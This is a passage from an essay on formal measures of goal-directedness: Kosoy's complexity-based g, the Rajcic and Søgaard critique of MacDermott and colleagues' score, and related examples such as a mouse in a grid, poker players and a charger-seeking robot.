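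If the penalty on running time is linear rather than logarithmic, as in Kosoy's version, g and the comparison with the table can give opposite verdicts. At λ = 10^−7 and T = 13, the bump robot's goal and planner total 55,976 bits and its table totals 16,382, so the goal is the worse description. But if no program with a smaller total than the table's achieves the goal as well, g is more than 16,300 bits. The planning takes too much computation to be worth repeating to predict the robot, but the finished policy is strong evidence that the planning happened somewhere.

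That place need not be the robot, because g depends only on the policy. Shah's table player has the same g as the program that runs minimax. Nobody can compute g exactly in practice. That would require showing that no program with low Levin complexity does as well, which is even harder than finding a single policy's simplest description by that measure. Kosoy lists the difficulty of evaluating g among the open problems.

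Kosoy first thought that g made sense only with a limit on computing resources, but later corrected this. If computing time is unlimited, the bound above shrinks to the planner's length, which would make g nearly useless. But the bound assumes that the planner finishes. The Solomonoff prior contains every computable environment and is not itself computable, so there may be no program that finds the best policy for it. Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed in this setting if no computable policy does as well, which means that the policy must also be uncomputable. Switching from one universal computer to another changes this version of g by only a constant. For a robot with a finite horizon and a known map, however, planning always finishes, so the bound applies.

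Even a high g might not single out one goal. Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals, meaning that if a policy has a high enough g for each of two goals, the best policy for the second goal is also nearly best for the first. She presented the conjecture as the opposite of Armstrong's view that behavior alone can't reveal preferences. Later in the same discussion, she wrote that she thought the formal statement was false, though another version might work.

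A system can have a high g for two goals even when the best policy for one does badly at the other. Suppose a system plays chess on even steps and Go on odd steps, and is superb at both. It has a high g for winning at each game, but the best policy for winning at Go may play chess at random. Combining the two goals would describe more of what the system does, but the definition of g doesn't require that. It only requires that the system's level of success at a goal be hard to match.

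### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their main target is the score that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The score is high if we can predict a system's behavior well by assuming that it is optimizing a given utility function. It ranges from a minimum for random choices to a maximum for choices that are always uniquely optimal.

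The first objections involve a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese in a grid. If the grid contains no cheese, every way of moving is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. If we replace the mouse with a stone, the stone can't move. And if we replace the cheese with a black hole, the mouse ends up there whatever it does.

Kosoy's g handles all three cases. Every policy does equally well, so the least complex one matches the mouse's score and g is about zero. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for a utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then the highest possible score as well as the lowest, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. A zero means that this grid provides no evidence about the mouse's interest in cheese, and they are right that it doesn't rule that interest out.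 The remedy is to watch the mouse in another grid. Rajcic and Søgaard regard these problems as technical and easy to address.

They give more weight to how finely to specify a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Does a tennis player want to win, or to win within a certain time? In general, how can an observer distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with n + 1?

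Counting bits does not always separate rival goals. Suppose "eat any cheese" takes 50 bits and "eat cheddar" takes 60. In grids where cheddar is the only cheese, both goals predict the same moves, and a difference of 10 bits is too small to rank them. The predictions differ when gouda is near the mouse and cheddar is farther away. If the mouse keeps going for the cheddar, "eat any cheese" gets at least one move wrong in each grid, and each correction takes about 2 bits. After 100 such grids, the corrections add up to about 200 bits, far more than the 10 bits saved by using the shorter goal.

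But this works only for differences that show up in behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy a mouse's goal of obtaining it. We are unlikely to learn that from how the mouse moves in any grid. If two goals lead to the same moves in every situation the description covers, only their lengths and running times can separate them, and the difference is usually too small to matter.

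Another objection is that the usual models assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem, as it was for the teams of robots. But it only makes goals harder to detect, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

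Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a goal can instead be found inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and used a second classifier to predict from each network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough data to judge, both a linear and a nonlinear version of this classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals aren't encoded directly in a network, because very different weights can serve the same goal.

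The experiment is weak evidence about planning because its networks sorted points into two groups, a task that requires no planning. The researchers also concede that their classifiers may have been the wrong kind for the job. In the Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied, simple classifiers did find plans, but they used the network's activity during play, not its weights.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where inspecting an agent's internals would settle the sign of its goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, which would exactly reverse the sign of her reward. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 1/2. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is *below* 1/2. Both make the same move, but we can see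 from the code which one is trying to win the money. However, we have to know that the variable labeled as the probability of winning really represents that probability, and brains and neural networks don't come with such labels.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on a model, and some researchers build this dependence into their definitions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defines an "as-if agent" only relative to a stated theory of rationality and its parameters. Under the theory used there, an agent tries to make some goal event as probable as possible.

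An observer can't necessarily get any result they want by choosing a suitable model. At T = 20, the bump robot's goal has a Kt about two million bits lower than the table's, a difference far larger than a change of programming language would normally erase. The preference for a competent charger-seeker over an incompetent charger-avoider is much more fragile, because it depends on a difference of a few bits at most and on the assumption that the robot is good at achieving its goal.
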